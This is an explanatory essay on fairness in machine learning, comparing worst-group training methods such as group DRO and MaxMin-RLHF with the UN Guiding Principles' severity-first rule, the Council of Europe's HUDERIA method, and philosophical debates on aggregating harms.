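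### Group distributionally robust optimisation

The best-known method is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues adapted it to modern neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). "Distributionally robust" means that the model should do well even if the mix of groups changes to the least favourable one, which contains only the worst-served group.

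The method gives every group a weight, and the weights add up to one. At each step, it picks a group at random, draws a training example from that group and measures the model's loss L on the example. It multiplies the group's weight by e^(ηL), where η sets how fast the weights change, and rescales all the weights to add up to one. It then adjusts the model to reduce the loss on the example, with a larger adjustment if the group's weight is larger.

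Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5, their losses are 0.2 and 1.0, and η is 0.5. After one draw from each group, the weights are about 0.40 and 0.60. If the losses stayed the same for ten draws each, the worse-served group would have 98% of the weight. In practice its loss falls, and the weight shifts to whichever group is now worst. The procedure takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

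Sagawa and colleagues tested training for the worst-served group on three tasks. In Waterbirds, a model classifies birds as water birds or land birds. Most of the 4,795 training photographs show water birds over water and land birds over land, and only 56 show a water bird on land. In CelebA, a model classifies a celebrity's hair as blond or dark, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training faces are blond men. In MultiNLI, a model determines whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions in the training data often contain words such as "never", so a model can learn to rely on those words and fail on sentence pairs that contain them but aren't contradictions.

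At first the method did little on two of the three tasks. The networks were large enough to memorise their training examples, which left almost no training loss in any group for the method to reduce. On new faces, ordinary training and group DRO were both 41.1% accurate on the worst group. The method worked once the researchers limited memorisation by stopping training early or penalising large values inside the network. The table shows accuracy on new examples with the best settings for each method. "Equal sampling" means ordinary training in which every group supplies the same number of examples.

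| Task | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Equal sampling: average | Equal sampling: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 63.7% | 95.1% | 88.0% | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 47.8% | 92.9% | 83.3% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 66.4% | 81.2% | 64.8% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

The two-point drop in average accuracy affects far more people than the 41-point gain for blond men. Of every 10,000 faces in CelebA, about 85 are blond men. Group DRO gets about 35 more of them right but makes about 235 more mistakes on everyone else, or nearly seven for each blond man it helps. Judged by total harm, Group DRO is worth using only if a mistake about a blond man does about seven times as much damage as one about anybody else. That is hard to believe when the task is classifying hair colour, but it could easily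 be true where mistakes stop benefit payments for the small group and cause a short delay for the large one.

Sagawa and colleagues also found that the smallest group in Waterbirds did 15.4 points worse on new photographs than on the training ones, while the largest did only 1.0 point worse. They therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training examples from the group and C sets the size of the correction. This is the opposite of how the Kearns test uses group size, because a small group now gets more weight than its measured loss alone would give it. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and the average fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. When they set C too high, the small groups did better at the expense of the large ones.

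### What newer studies find

Researchers still build on group DRO. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026), for example, adapts it to training under privacy limits. But a simpler technique, which retrains only the last layer of an ordinary model on data with equal numbers from each group, now does about as well on the old tests. In published results, its accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds is 92.9%, slightly higher than group DRO's.

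Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) studied systems that can give more than one answer when they are unsure, in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*. Developers set a confidence threshold so that the answers include the right one about 90% of the time. With one threshold for all images, an ordinary model's answers included the right bird for 89% of images overall but only 51% of images of water birds on land.

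Giving each group its own threshold closed most of that gap without any retraining. The choice of training method changed the worst group's figure by up to 35.8 percentage points with a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 with separate thresholds. This repair is attractive for a team with little money, but it mostly makes the system report its own uncertainty more accurately. When there are only two possible answers, a system that always gives both is never wrong, but it is useless. Octadion and colleagues found that training for the worst group tended to give that group fewer double answers, though the evidence was too weak to rank the methods. A team that wants useful answers as well as reliable ones may need both separate thresholds and worst-group training.

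### When badly served users leave

Average-loss training can also make a group smaller. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled a service that developers keep retraining on data from its current users. For each group,

users next round = users now × share who stay + new users,

and the share who stay falls as the group's loss rises.

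In the simplest version, the share of a group's users who leave each round equals the group's error rate. If 1,000 new people from a group join each round and the error rate is 10%, the group settles at 10,000 users, because 1,000 then leave each round. At an error rate of 20%, it settles at 5,000. One group can therefore end up twice the size of another even though equal numbers join both. The smaller group then has less weight in training the next model, so its error rate may rise further and cause more of its members to leave. If the rate reached 40%, only 2,500 would remain.

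Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups that started equal in size and equally well served. In most runs, small random differences still caused one group's accuracy to fall rapidly after about 300 rounds of retraining.

The researchers then tested the idea on people, using autocomplete systems trained on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They varied the share of African-American English from 10% to 90% and, for each mix, trained one system with ordinary methods and one with their remedy. A thousand online workers each retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects using one system, then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using it. When the researchers fed these answers into the model, the remedy raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention from 70% to 85%. The majority's satisfaction and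 retention fell only slightly.

The gain in retention matters because, with the same number of new users, a group that keeps 85% of its members each round settles at twice the size of one that keeps 70%. The experiment supports the link between bad service and leaving, but the researchers simulated the later rounds instead of following real users over time, and a worker retyping a tweet in African-American English may not speak the dialect. People also can't always leave. If an employer requires an automated interview, an applicant has to use it however badly it works.

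### A remedy without group labels

Many services do not know which users belong to which group, so Hashimoto and colleagues designed their remedy to work without labels. It sets a cut-off η on the loss, ignores every example below it, and minimises the average of

(loss − η)²

over all the data, with the ignored examples counting as zero. If η is 0.5, examples with losses of 0.4, 1.0 and 1.5 count for 0, 0.25 and 1. The third example therefore counts four times as much as the second, although its loss is only one and a half times as large. If a badly served minority produces most of the high losses, the training concentrates on it without anyone having named it.

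Group size still matters because the developer chooses η by assuming a minimum share for the smallest group, and the mathematical guarantee covers only groups at least that large. The simulation is somewhat reassuring, since accuracy for a minority of 1% stayed at about 75% even though the settings assumed a minimum share of 20%.

High losses don't always come from a minority, though. They can come from mislabelled examples or from bad data that someone deliberately feeds the system, and the method then concentrates on those. Hashimoto and colleagues call the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not be the ones who have suffered historical discrimination.

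### Where to spend a data budget

A team can change the data instead of the training objective. Equal sampling is the easiest way, and on CelebA it gave most of the benefit of group DRO. But on MultiNLI it did worse than ordinary training, both on average and for the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues think it gave the rare group too much weight, which made the model worse on the others. Equal sampling also repeats rare examples without adding information. In 4,795 draws from Waterbirds, each of the 56 images of water birds on land would appear about 21 times.

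New examples do add information, and the C/√n correction gives a rough guide to dividing them among groups. It assumes that a group's extra error on new cases is inversely proportional to the square root of n, the group's number of examples. Suppose a team can buy a fixed number of examples, one group makes up 10% of users, and each group learns only from its own data. In the table, extra error is scaled so that a group supplying all the examples has a value of 1.

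| Share of examples from the small group | Extra error, small group | Extra error, large group | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.16 | 1.05 | 1.26 |
| 19% | 2.29 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| 31% | 1.80 | 1.20 | 1.26 |
| 50% | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

On these assumptions, even a team that cares only about the average should give the small group nearly twice its proportional share of the sample. Giving the group about three times its share, or 31%, would leave the average no worse than proportional sampling would. Between 31% and 50%, the small group still gains, but the average is worse than under proportional sampling, and the team has to decide whether the gains are worth it. Above 50%, the large group has the greater extra error, so even the worst-group principle doesn't support going further.

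The best split also depends on what examples cost. If an example from the small group costs four times as much as one from the large group, the best split for the average has only about 8% of examples from the small group, slightly below its share. The square-root rule is only a rule of thumb, partly because data from one group often improves a model's results for another. For instance, when Google added recordings of disordered speech, they helped without hurting typical speakers until the researchers weighted them very heavily.

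### When groups want different answers

Extra data helps a group when the model's training data has too little about it, but helps less when two groups want different answers from the same model. Chatbot developers face this conflict when they train on human preferences. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

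A single reward model learns a weighted average of everyone's preferences. Suppose 80% of raters are in a group that prefers long answers nine times out of ten, and the other 20% are in a group that prefers short answers just as often. Overall, raters choose the long answer 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), so the reward model favours long answers. Collecting more ratings in the same proportions makes the 74% estimate more precise, but the model still favours long answers.

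In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured this with two groups of simulated raters whose preferences differed. The table shows how often a single reward model correctly predicted each group's choice, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
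| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

A minority outnumbered only two to one already did no better than guessing. Raising its share from one rater in 11 to one in three helped by less than 7 points, while raising it from one in three to one half helped by more than 21. Khanuja and colleagues found nearly the reverse for Indian languages, where the first few hundred examples helped most. A small increase in a minority's share may help little when the problem is disagreement.

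Chakraborty and colleagues propose using several reward models. Their method assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats until the assignments settle. In their tests, it had sorted all the raters correctly after four rounds. At each step of the chatbot's training, the method then finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the chatbot to raise that group's expected reward.

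In one test, GPT-4 compared each trained chatbot's answers with the original chatbot's, according to each group's preferences. The new method won 57.5% of comparisons for the first group and 60.0% for the second. A chatbot trained with a single reward model, with the groups at a ratio of ten to one, won 55.1% and 45.1%. A chatbot trained with a single reward model on equal numbers from each group is a fairer comparison, because the raters for the new method also seem to have been evenly split. It won 56.0% and 52.0%, so the new method gained about 8 points for the second group with no loss for the first, though the test used only 50 instructions.

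The method also has to compare rewards between groups. Each group's reward model is trained only on which answers people prefer, so adding 10 points to every score leaves its predictions unchanged. But it would make that group look 10 points better off, and training might never prioritize it. Which group counts as worst off therefore depends partly on how the developers align the scales, and the raters' choices don't determine that alignment.

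### Gains that are only noise

Developers can also try to help the worst-served group by rewording a model's instructions, which is much cheaper than retraining. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) tested whether the gains from this are real. They used programs that search for better prompts, then compared the resulting prompts with a starting prompt on three tasks.

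In one task, the model had to detect toxic comments that mentioned any of eight identity groups. The best of 36 prompts raised the worst group's accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. But even if none of the prompts were better than the original, picking the best of 36 would produce an average gain of 2.7 points by chance. Every group had the same number of test comments, so the problem of chance gains was not confined to small groups. It was also uncertain which group was the worst, because when the researchers redrew the test data at random, the group that originally had the lowest accuracy came last less than half the time.

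The worst-group score can also understate progress. In a multilingual version of the task, one prompt raised accuracy for Amharic, the lowest-scoring language at the start, by 6.1 points. German slipped slightly, probably by chance, and became the lowest-scoring language, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points. Marchenko and Somov recommend reporting the gain for the group that started lowest alongside the change in the worst-group score.

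Adding groups makes real gains harder to detect. On MultiNLI, 17 of 22 prompts showed a significant gain when the researchers used the whole test set, but none did when they divided the same examples at random into ten groups. Four prompts that passed these checks significantly helped the initially worst group with one model, but none helped it with either of two other models, and two made it significantly worse off with at least one of them. A team that switches to a new model would have to test its prompts again.

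### Everyone above the bottom

Worst-group training also gives no weight to anyone except the worst-served group. Suppose a system is 60% accurate for one group and 90% accurate for another of the same size, and an alternative is 61% accurate for the first and 70% for the second. Worst-group training favours the alternative, even though it raises the first group's accuracy by only one point and lowers the second's by 20.

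Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, set out less extreme rules. One is priority weighting, which maximises

k × benefit to the worse-off group + benefit to the better-off group,

with k greater than 1. In the example, a team would choose the alternative only if k were above 20. Worst-group training is the limiting case in which k is infinite. Another rule sets a minimum that every group should reach and accepts inequality above it. If the minimum were 60%, the team could keep the first system.

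Training for the worst-served group can also waste effort on errors that training can't fix. If 30% of a group's labels are wrong, a model that gets every case right would still score only about 70% on that group. Group DRO may keep giving that group most of the weight while another group has errors that better training would fix. A team can reduce this problem by comparing each group's result with the best achievable result for that group, though it has to estimate the latter.

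Group DRO switches its focus when another group becomes the worst served, but a team that helps groups strictly in order may run out of money before it reaches the next one. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares strict ranking with fixed shares for services such as housing. Suppose 100 people are in the top category and 300 in the next, and there are 150 places. Strict ranking serves everyone in the first category and 17% of the second. If the budget falls to 100 places, strict ranking serves nobody in the second. If the first category instead gets 60% of places and the second 40%, the same cut reduces the first category's chances from 90% to 60% and the second's from 20% to 13%. Fixed shares leave some people in the greatest need without help, so they are a better choice when the ranking is uncertain or the categories are close in need.

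Group DRO uses group labels throughout training, so someone has to decide which groups to label. If nobody labels people who stutter, a speech recogniser can fail them and still have an excellent worst-group score. Training without labels, as Hashimoto and colleagues do, avoids this decision but makes it harder to check who benefited.

### Closing a gap without helping anyone

Many fairness methods aim for equal results between groups, which is a different goal from helping the worst-served group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, show how aiming for equal results can lead to levelling down. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose it catches 70 of every 100 cases among Black patients and 85 of every 100 among white patients. The developers lower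 the threshold for calling a Black patient high-risk, so the system catches 78 of every 100 cases among Black patients but raises more false alarms. They judge that lowering the threshold further would cause too many false alarms.

The system still catches seven fewer cases in every 100 among Black patients with cancer than among white patients with cancer. The developers could close this gap by relabelling some white patients as low-risk until the system catches only 78 in every 100 of their cases too. The system would then pass a test of equality, but no Black patient would be better off, and seven more white patients in every 100 with cancer would go unwarned.

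Developers rarely choose this outcome deliberately. Their software looks for the most accurate system that satisfies the equality rule, and changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least. Both groups have such predictions, so the software raises one group's rate and lowers the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran example code from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. They also cite research on computer vision in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap by making the system miss more cases in every group. Readers of fairness reports may not notice, because the reports often give only the difference between groups.

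*When mitigating bias is unfair* (Krco, Laugel and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the same problem with two corrected models that have identical scores for accuracy and fairness. One rejects a man whom the original model accepted, and ends up accepting a third of applicants. The other accepts a woman whom the original model rejected, and ends up accepting two thirds. The paper also tests several correction methods on real datasets. Fewer than 9% of the people whose decision was changed by at least one method had it changed by every method. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also identifies cases in which rules meant to increase fairness made some subgroups significantly worse off.

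Training for the worst-served group gives no reason to lower the white patients' figure, since that doesn't raise the lowest one, but it gives no reason to protect that figure either. If the worst-served group is stuck at 78, a system that catches 85 cases in the other group gets the same worst-group score as one that catches 78. A team can avoid this by breaking ties with the average or the second-worst group's result.

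Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer minimum rates. A hospital might require the system to catch at least 78% of cases in every group, and raise that minimum as its tests improve. The rate for White patients could then stay at 85%. The minimum applies equally to small and large groups, but someone has to choose it, and setting it too high could produce more false alarms than doctors can follow up.

### The price of fairness

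Sometimes helping one group really does mean taking something from another, as when a clinic has only 100 specialist appointments. The price of fairness is the total benefit that such a choice gives up. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, define it as

greatest total benefit with no fairness rule / greatest total benefit under the rule,

and count benefit as the number of people who receive the resource and needed it. A price of 1 means that fairness costs nothing.

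The loss from imposing a fairness rule can grow without limit when a system knows much more about one group than another. Suppose two groups have 10,000 people each, and 100 in each group have a disease. In the first group, good medical records let the clinic pick out 100 people who each have a 90% chance of being ill. In the second, the records are so poor that everyone appears to have a 1% chance. With no fairness rule, the first group gets all 100 appointments, and the clinic finds about 90 people with the disease.

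Max-min fairness maximises the benefit to the group that benefits least, so here it requires the clinic to find the same number of patients in each group. Equal opportunity requires the clinic to find the same share of each group's sick people, which is the same requirement here because both groups have 100 sick people. Under either rule, the clinic gives about 99 appointments to the second group and one to the first, and finds about one patient in each. The price of fairness is about 45. It would be even higher if the disease were rarer in both groups and the clinic's information about the first group were still as good.

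Bachmat and Livni Navon recommend a form of proportional fairness, which maximises

sum of (group's share of the population × log of its average benefit).

The logarithm makes the first few patients found in a group count for much more than later ones, but each extra patient still counts for something. In the example, each group gets 50 appointments, and the clinic finds about 45 patients in the first group and perhaps one in the second. This keeps just over half of the original benefit. The researchers prove that for two groups of equal size, the rule always keeps at least about half if the predicted risks are accurate.

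When the groups are unequal, the guarantee depends on their size. If the poorly documented group were 2% of the population, the rule would give it two of the 100 appointments. The clinic would keep about 98% of the benefit, partly because the small group gets so little. Weighting by size makes sense in this case because the result doesn't change if someone splits a group at random into two. But two appointments may be too few if the disease is more severe in the small group, because the formula gives every patient found the same value.

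The researchers also propose a version of equal opportunity that compares what each group gets with what it could have got if it had received every appointment. The first group could have had 90 patients found and the second about one, so the rule splits the appointments equally, as proportional fairness does. This takes account of gaps that the clinic cannot close with the information it has. But the rule's guarantee is weaker when there are many groups, and with 20 groups it is guaranteed to keep only a twentieth of the greatest possible benefit.

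All these values for the price of fairness assume that the clinic's information is fixed. If better records let the clinic identify 100 people in the second group who each have a 30% chance of being ill, max-min fairness would give that group 75 appointments and the first group 25. The clinic would find about 45 patients instead of two, and the price of fairness would fall from about 45 to 2.

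## The United Nations rule that the most severe harms come first

Worst-group training starts from the group that a system serves worst. Under Principle 24 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should start from the worst harm, whichever group suffers it. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles unanimously in 2011. Under them, every company, whatever its size or industry, should avoid harming people's human rights and deal with any such harm it is involved in. The Principles are not a treaty, and a company's legal liability depends mostly on national law.

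Under Principle 24, a company that can't deal with all these harms at once should start with those that are most severe or that a delay would make impossible to put right. According to the official commentary, reproduced in Shift's *Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights*, a company judges severity by comparing its harms with one another, not with a fixed threshold.

### Scale, scope and irremediability

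Severity depends on scale, scope and irremediability. Scale is how grave the harm is, so despite its name it is close to severity per person. Scope is the number of people affected, including those the harm has yet to reach. Irremediability is how hard it is to return people to their previous position or an equivalent one.

None of the rankings of groups A and B accounted for irremediability. United Nations guidance from 2012 gives the example of workers whom a company has unfairly dismissed. If the company delays putting this right, they may have to move away to find work, which makes it difficult to reinstate them. Money is a remedy only as far as it can restore what people had. If a system wrongly stops a benefit payment, the agency can pay the arrears a week later, but arrears paid after an eviction don't bring back the home. Group B's harm therefore gets harder to repair the longer a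 team leaves it.

A harm can count as severe on any one of these grounds. The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *Severe Human Rights Impact* uses the words "one or more". A grave harm to a few people can therefore come first. Unlike New York's audit rule, the UN rule has no minimum group size.

The rule covers only harms that reduce someone's ability to enjoy a human right. A wrongly stopped benefit payment clearly qualifies, because one of the UN's main human rights treaties includes a right to social security. Having to repeat a request probably doesn't, unless the system makes people repeat themselves because of their race or disability, which could be discrimination.

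Companies also can't make up for a harm by doing good elsewhere. The United Nations says there is no human rights equivalent of a carbon offset. If an update to a benefits system speeds up most people's payments but wrongly stops a few, the company is still responsible for the stopped payments.

### Severity before probability

Many risk methods multiply the size of a harm by its likelihood. Suppose one fault has a 1% chance of causing someone 100 points of harm and another is certain to cause someone 2 points. The first scores 1 and the second scores 2, so the milder harm ranks higher. The United Nations accepts that probability matters for harms that haven't happened yet, but says a low probability alone can't justify giving a severe harm lower priority. A company that wants to delay acting on such a harm has to consider whether it could remedy it afterwards.

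This also removes one way for group size to affect a ranking unnoticed. A team can't rank group B lower on the grounds that a randomly chosen user is unlikely to belong to it.

Taken literally, the rule could require a company to work on preventing a one-in-a-billion catastrophe while people suffer slightly less severe harms every day. Kernell and Veiberg (2020) offer a more workable version in *Guidance on HRIA of Digital Activities*, written for the Danish Institute for Human Rights. A company first identifies the severe harms and, if there are too many to handle at once, uses likelihood to choose among them.

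### Lantern

BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023) shows how the rule works on a real technology. Through Lantern, technology companies warn one another about suspected online child sexual abuse by sharing "signals", such as web addresses, account names and digital fingerprints of known images. The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance, runs Lantern and commissioned BSR, a non-profit that advises companies, to look for harms the programme itself might cause.

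BSR used scope, scale, remediability and likelihood, each with five levels described in words. The levels of scale run from harm unlikely to affect someone's health or livelihood up to certain death or irreversible injury. BSR then examined four ways Lantern could harm people.

| Source of harm | Scope | Scale | Can a remedy restore people's position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting and sharing data | Large | Least to most serious | Perhaps not, once private information is out |
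| Companies acting on signals | Large | Serious to life-threatening | Sometimes: a company can restore an account, but not undo an arrest |
| Government involvement | Large | Serious to life-threatening | Sometimes |
| Unintended effects on children | Small | More serious, because children are vulnerable | Less likely than for adults |

The rule is meant for cases like the one in the last row. BSR rated the scope small because there are fewer children than adults, but still treated the harm as a priority. A child wrongly excluded from several platforms may lose contact with friends and access to schoolwork, and BSR judged that this could do more damage than excluding an adult.

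The assessment also cites a person BSR interviewed, who reported that some models companies use to estimate age are less accurate for children of colour and more often overestimate their age. The consequences can be very grave, because an image of such a child's abuse may pass as an image of an adult.

BSR called its prioritisation "more directional than precise". It did not combine the four criteria into a score, so two assessors could read the same table and disagree about whether data sharing or the effects on children should come first. The levels of scope are also coarse. The middle one is a majority of users, so harms to 40% and to 0.1% of users both fall below it. This limits how much the number of people affected can influence the ranking, but it also hides a 400-fold difference in that number.

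Severity ratings supplement technical testing. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* describes human rights assessments as more qualitative than quantitative, and able to use the results of technical assessments as inputs. For example, a disaggregated evaluation might show that a model misjudges the age of one group of children twice as often as another. The severity criteria then help a company decide how urgent the problem is.

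### The Council of Europe's method

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) applies similar ideas to AI. The Council is an intergovernmental human rights organisation, separate from the European Union, and its method is voluntary. An organisation using the method first analyses the system and its setting, then consults the people it may affect, assesses the risks in detail and draws up a plan to reduce them. It can skip the later steps for a system unlikely to do harm.

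HUDERIA assesses risk by scale, scope, reversibility and probability. Scope includes how many people are affected, whether they are vulnerable, and how long the effects last. Assessors also consider exposure, the share of a group that the system harms. In the Council's example, people on low incomes may be highly exposed to a model that allocates public benefits.

HUDERIA differs from Principle 24 mainly in how the criteria combine. Probability and severity together guide which harms come first, and HUDERIA includes no warning against ranking a severe harm lower because it is unlikely. The Council suggests that any method for combining the criteria may consider both grave harms to few people and mild harms to many, but it lets each organisation choose the method, which can be a formula, a risk matrix or qualitative judgement. A team could follow HUDERIA equally faithfully by multiplying the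 criteria together and ranking group A first, or by putting gravity first and choosing group B.

Under HUDERIA, organisations also ask early on whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks. This lets them count gains for some people against harms to others, which the UN's stricter rule forbids, although they can also reject a system outright as incompatible with human rights.

### Measuring scope as a share of a group

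Kernell and Veiberg give more specific instructions, grading scope, scale and irremediability on three levels. A harm gets the top grade for scope if it affects more than 20% of the population in the area or more than 50% of an identifiable group. In their example, a harm affects only 0.1% of a platform's users, who make up 25% of a religious minority. They consider the 25% figure more relevant.

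Their grades fit groups A and B well if the area is the product's million users and the harm reaches every member of each group.

| | Group A: repeating requests | Group B: wrongly stopped payments |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Top grade: 30% of all users | Top grade: the whole of an identifiable group |
| Scale | Bottom grade | Middle grade: loss of livelihood |
| Irremediability | Bottom grade: easy to put right | At least the middle grade if people lose homes or fall into debt |

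The two groups tie on scope and B ranks higher on every other criterion, so nobody has to decide how many repeated requests are as bad as one stopped payment.

Measuring scope this way works better as a test for discrimination than as a measure of harm. Suppose the system stopped the payments of 2,000 people scattered at random among the million users. The harm would affect about 0.2% of every group, so its scope would get the lowest grade, though each of the 2,000 would be just as badly off. The result also depends on what counts as a group. If an assessor defines the group as the people the system harmed, the share is always 100%. Assessors therefore need to define the groups before they see the errors.

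### One man and millions of viewers

Putting grave harms to a few people first assumes that many small harms don't simply add up to something worse. *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) quotes an example that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon used to test this assumption. Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is mashed, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Nobody can free him without turning off the transmitter for 15 minutes, and millions of people are watching a World Cup match that won't finish for another hour. Waiting won't make his injury worse. May the station leave him there until the match is over?

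Scanlon thinks the station may not leave Jones in agony, however many people are watching. Under his contractualism, an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. People can object only on their own behalf, so the viewers can't pool their complaints. The station has to compare Jones with one viewer at a time, and an hour of agony is plainly worse than missing a quarter of an hour of football.

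Bertram, posting during the 2006 World Cup, could imagine some Harvard philosophers acting at once but doubted that most people would agree with them. The remark is partly a joke, but it is a good reason not to rely too much on one example. Other philosophers have generally taken the case more seriously. Hart, for instance, treats rescuing Jones as something a good theory in this area should require.

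Principle 24 would also put Jones first, but partly for a different reason. Missing part of a match hardly affects anyone's human rights, so the viewers' loss would barely count. The scale of Jones's suffering is enough to decide the case, even though its scope is one person and the delay would do no permanent damage.

Scanlon's method compares one person in group A, who has to repeat a request, with one person in group B, who has lost a benefit payment. Group B comes first, and would still come first if group A had 300 million members.

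### Whether numbers count at all

Comparing people one at a time doesn't settle whom to help when the harms are equal. Politika describes a rescuer who can reach only one of two islands before the sea covers them. One island has one person on it and the other has two. Most people would save the two, but each person stands to lose the same thing, so comparing them in pairs produces a tie.

Scanlon breaks the tie by considering the second person on the other island. If the rescuer would do the same whether or not that person were there, the person could complain that their life had made no difference. The extra person therefore decides which island the rescuer should go to. This gives the answer most people want, but it looks a lot like counting. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many principles of this kind are aggregation under a different name.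 Scanlon himself later called his book's treatment of aggregation "the part that seemed to me least satisfactory", in a reply quoted by Zhang (2024) in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*.

John Taurek took a more radical view in a 1977 essay, *Should the Numbers Count?* In his main example, someone has enough of a drug to save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. Taurek would toss a coin, because that gives all six an equal chance of survival. He argued that suffering doesn't add up across people, so many people's mild headaches don't amount to anyone having a migraine, and if the five die, each of them loses one life. Parfit's remark that "each counts for one" comes from a reply to this essay.

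Taurek's reasoning seems to favour B over A, since anyone in B has more to lose than anyone in A. But if the same fault stopped payments to 300,000 people in one group and 2,000 in another, a team that followed his reasoning and could help only one group would toss a coin. Very few people would accept that from a benefits agency.

The case against adding up small harms doesn't depend on Taurek's conclusion. One can consistently count people when they face the same harm and refuse to let trivial harms outweigh grave ones. van Gils (2019) calls the question about equal harms "the number problem" and the one about unequal harms "the aggregation problem", and argues that the aggregation problem should have priority. Fairness teams also face the aggregation problem more often, because the faults on their lists are rarely equally bad.

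### Deaths that people accept for convenience

Alastair Norcross argues that small harms do add up, and that nearly everyone already acts as if they did. One of his arguments, in *Comparing Harms*, is about speed limits. A lower national limit would save lives every year, but governments don't impose one, largely because it would slow a great many journeys. Most people don't think this is wrong, so they seem to accept that convenience for millions can outweigh some deaths.

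Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, gives a second argument with more explicit steps. Norcross first claims that one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death. This is hard to deny, since the risk would kill five people on average. Norcross then claims that it is better for five million people to run this risk than for a large number of people to have a moderate headache for a day. This is plausible because people take similar risks for similar benefits, for instance when they drive to a pharmacy for painkillers. If both claims are true, one death is better than all those headaches, so enough headaches can outweigh a life.

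According to *Outline of a taxonomy of approaches to aggregation*, Norcross even holds that it would be permissible to kill an innocent person to prevent some finite number of headaches, and he finds the principle behind this "not particularly unpalatable".

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step is wrong. The most promising reply is that both arguments rely on people sharing the risk and the benefit. Most drivers gain from faster roads and also risk dying on them, so each can have a reason to accept the arrangement in advance. Jones, however, is certain to suffer, and nothing he gains from the broadcast makes up for it.

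The same distinction matters for groups A and B. Suppose both faults affected users at random. Each user's average loss would then be 0.3 points from A's fault and 0.2 from B's. If the team could repair only one fault completely, users who cared about their average loss would all choose A's, which is also the fault that ranking by total harm would put first.

But suppose the system stops payments only for people who live on unnamed roads. People on named roads would then be accepting a risk that only others face. Norcross's argument is weakest for faults that fall more heavily on some groups than on others, which are the faults fairness work looks for. It works better for rare errors that could happen to anyone.

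### Adding only harms that are close enough

Most people's judgements fall between Scanlon's and Norcross's. Voorhoeve (2014) observes in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* that many people believe we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden before saving one from death. This belief conflicts with always helping the person with the most at stake. Many also believe that we should save one person from death before sparing any number of people a very minor harm, which conflicts with adding everything up.

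*On Limited Aggregation* describes Voorhoeve's solution, which is to add up only the relevant claims. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help, and it is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would be without help. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. The decision-maker chooses the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, counting stronger ones for more.

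To apply this to groups A and B, a team needs a threshold. Suppose a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim, and strength depends only on the points at stake. B's claims are 100 points each, so A's claims would need to be at least 10 points to be relevant. They are only 1 point each, so B comes first, however many people A has. If A's harm were 20 points each, its claims would be relevant, and A would come first because its total would be 6 million points against B's 200,000.

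The threshold has the strange effect that one more point of harm per person in B can reverse a 15-to-1 result. If B's harm were 10 points each, A's claims would still be relevant, and A would win by 300,000 points to 20,000. If B's harm were 11 points each, A's claims would not count, and B would win. A team could soften this effect by reducing the weight of a claim gradually as the gap between the harms grows, but it would still have to decide how quickly.

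Philosophers still disagree about whether any version of limited aggregation is coherent. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* defends the approach against an objection from Joe Horton, but accepts that the objection rules out some versions. For a fairness team, the general idea is probably more useful than an exact threshold. Before adding up harms, the team can ask whether people in the larger group could seriously compare their own losses with those of people in the smaller group.

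### Giving more weight to people who are worse off

Parfit's priority view, the idea behind priority weighting, also favours people who are badly off, but it doesn't exclude small harms, because the team still adds up all the weighted benefits. If both repairs would work completely, A's is worth 300,000 points and B's 200,000. B comes first if a point for someone in B counts more than 1.5 times as much as a point for someone in A. With a weight of 2, B's repair is worth 400,000 weighted points.

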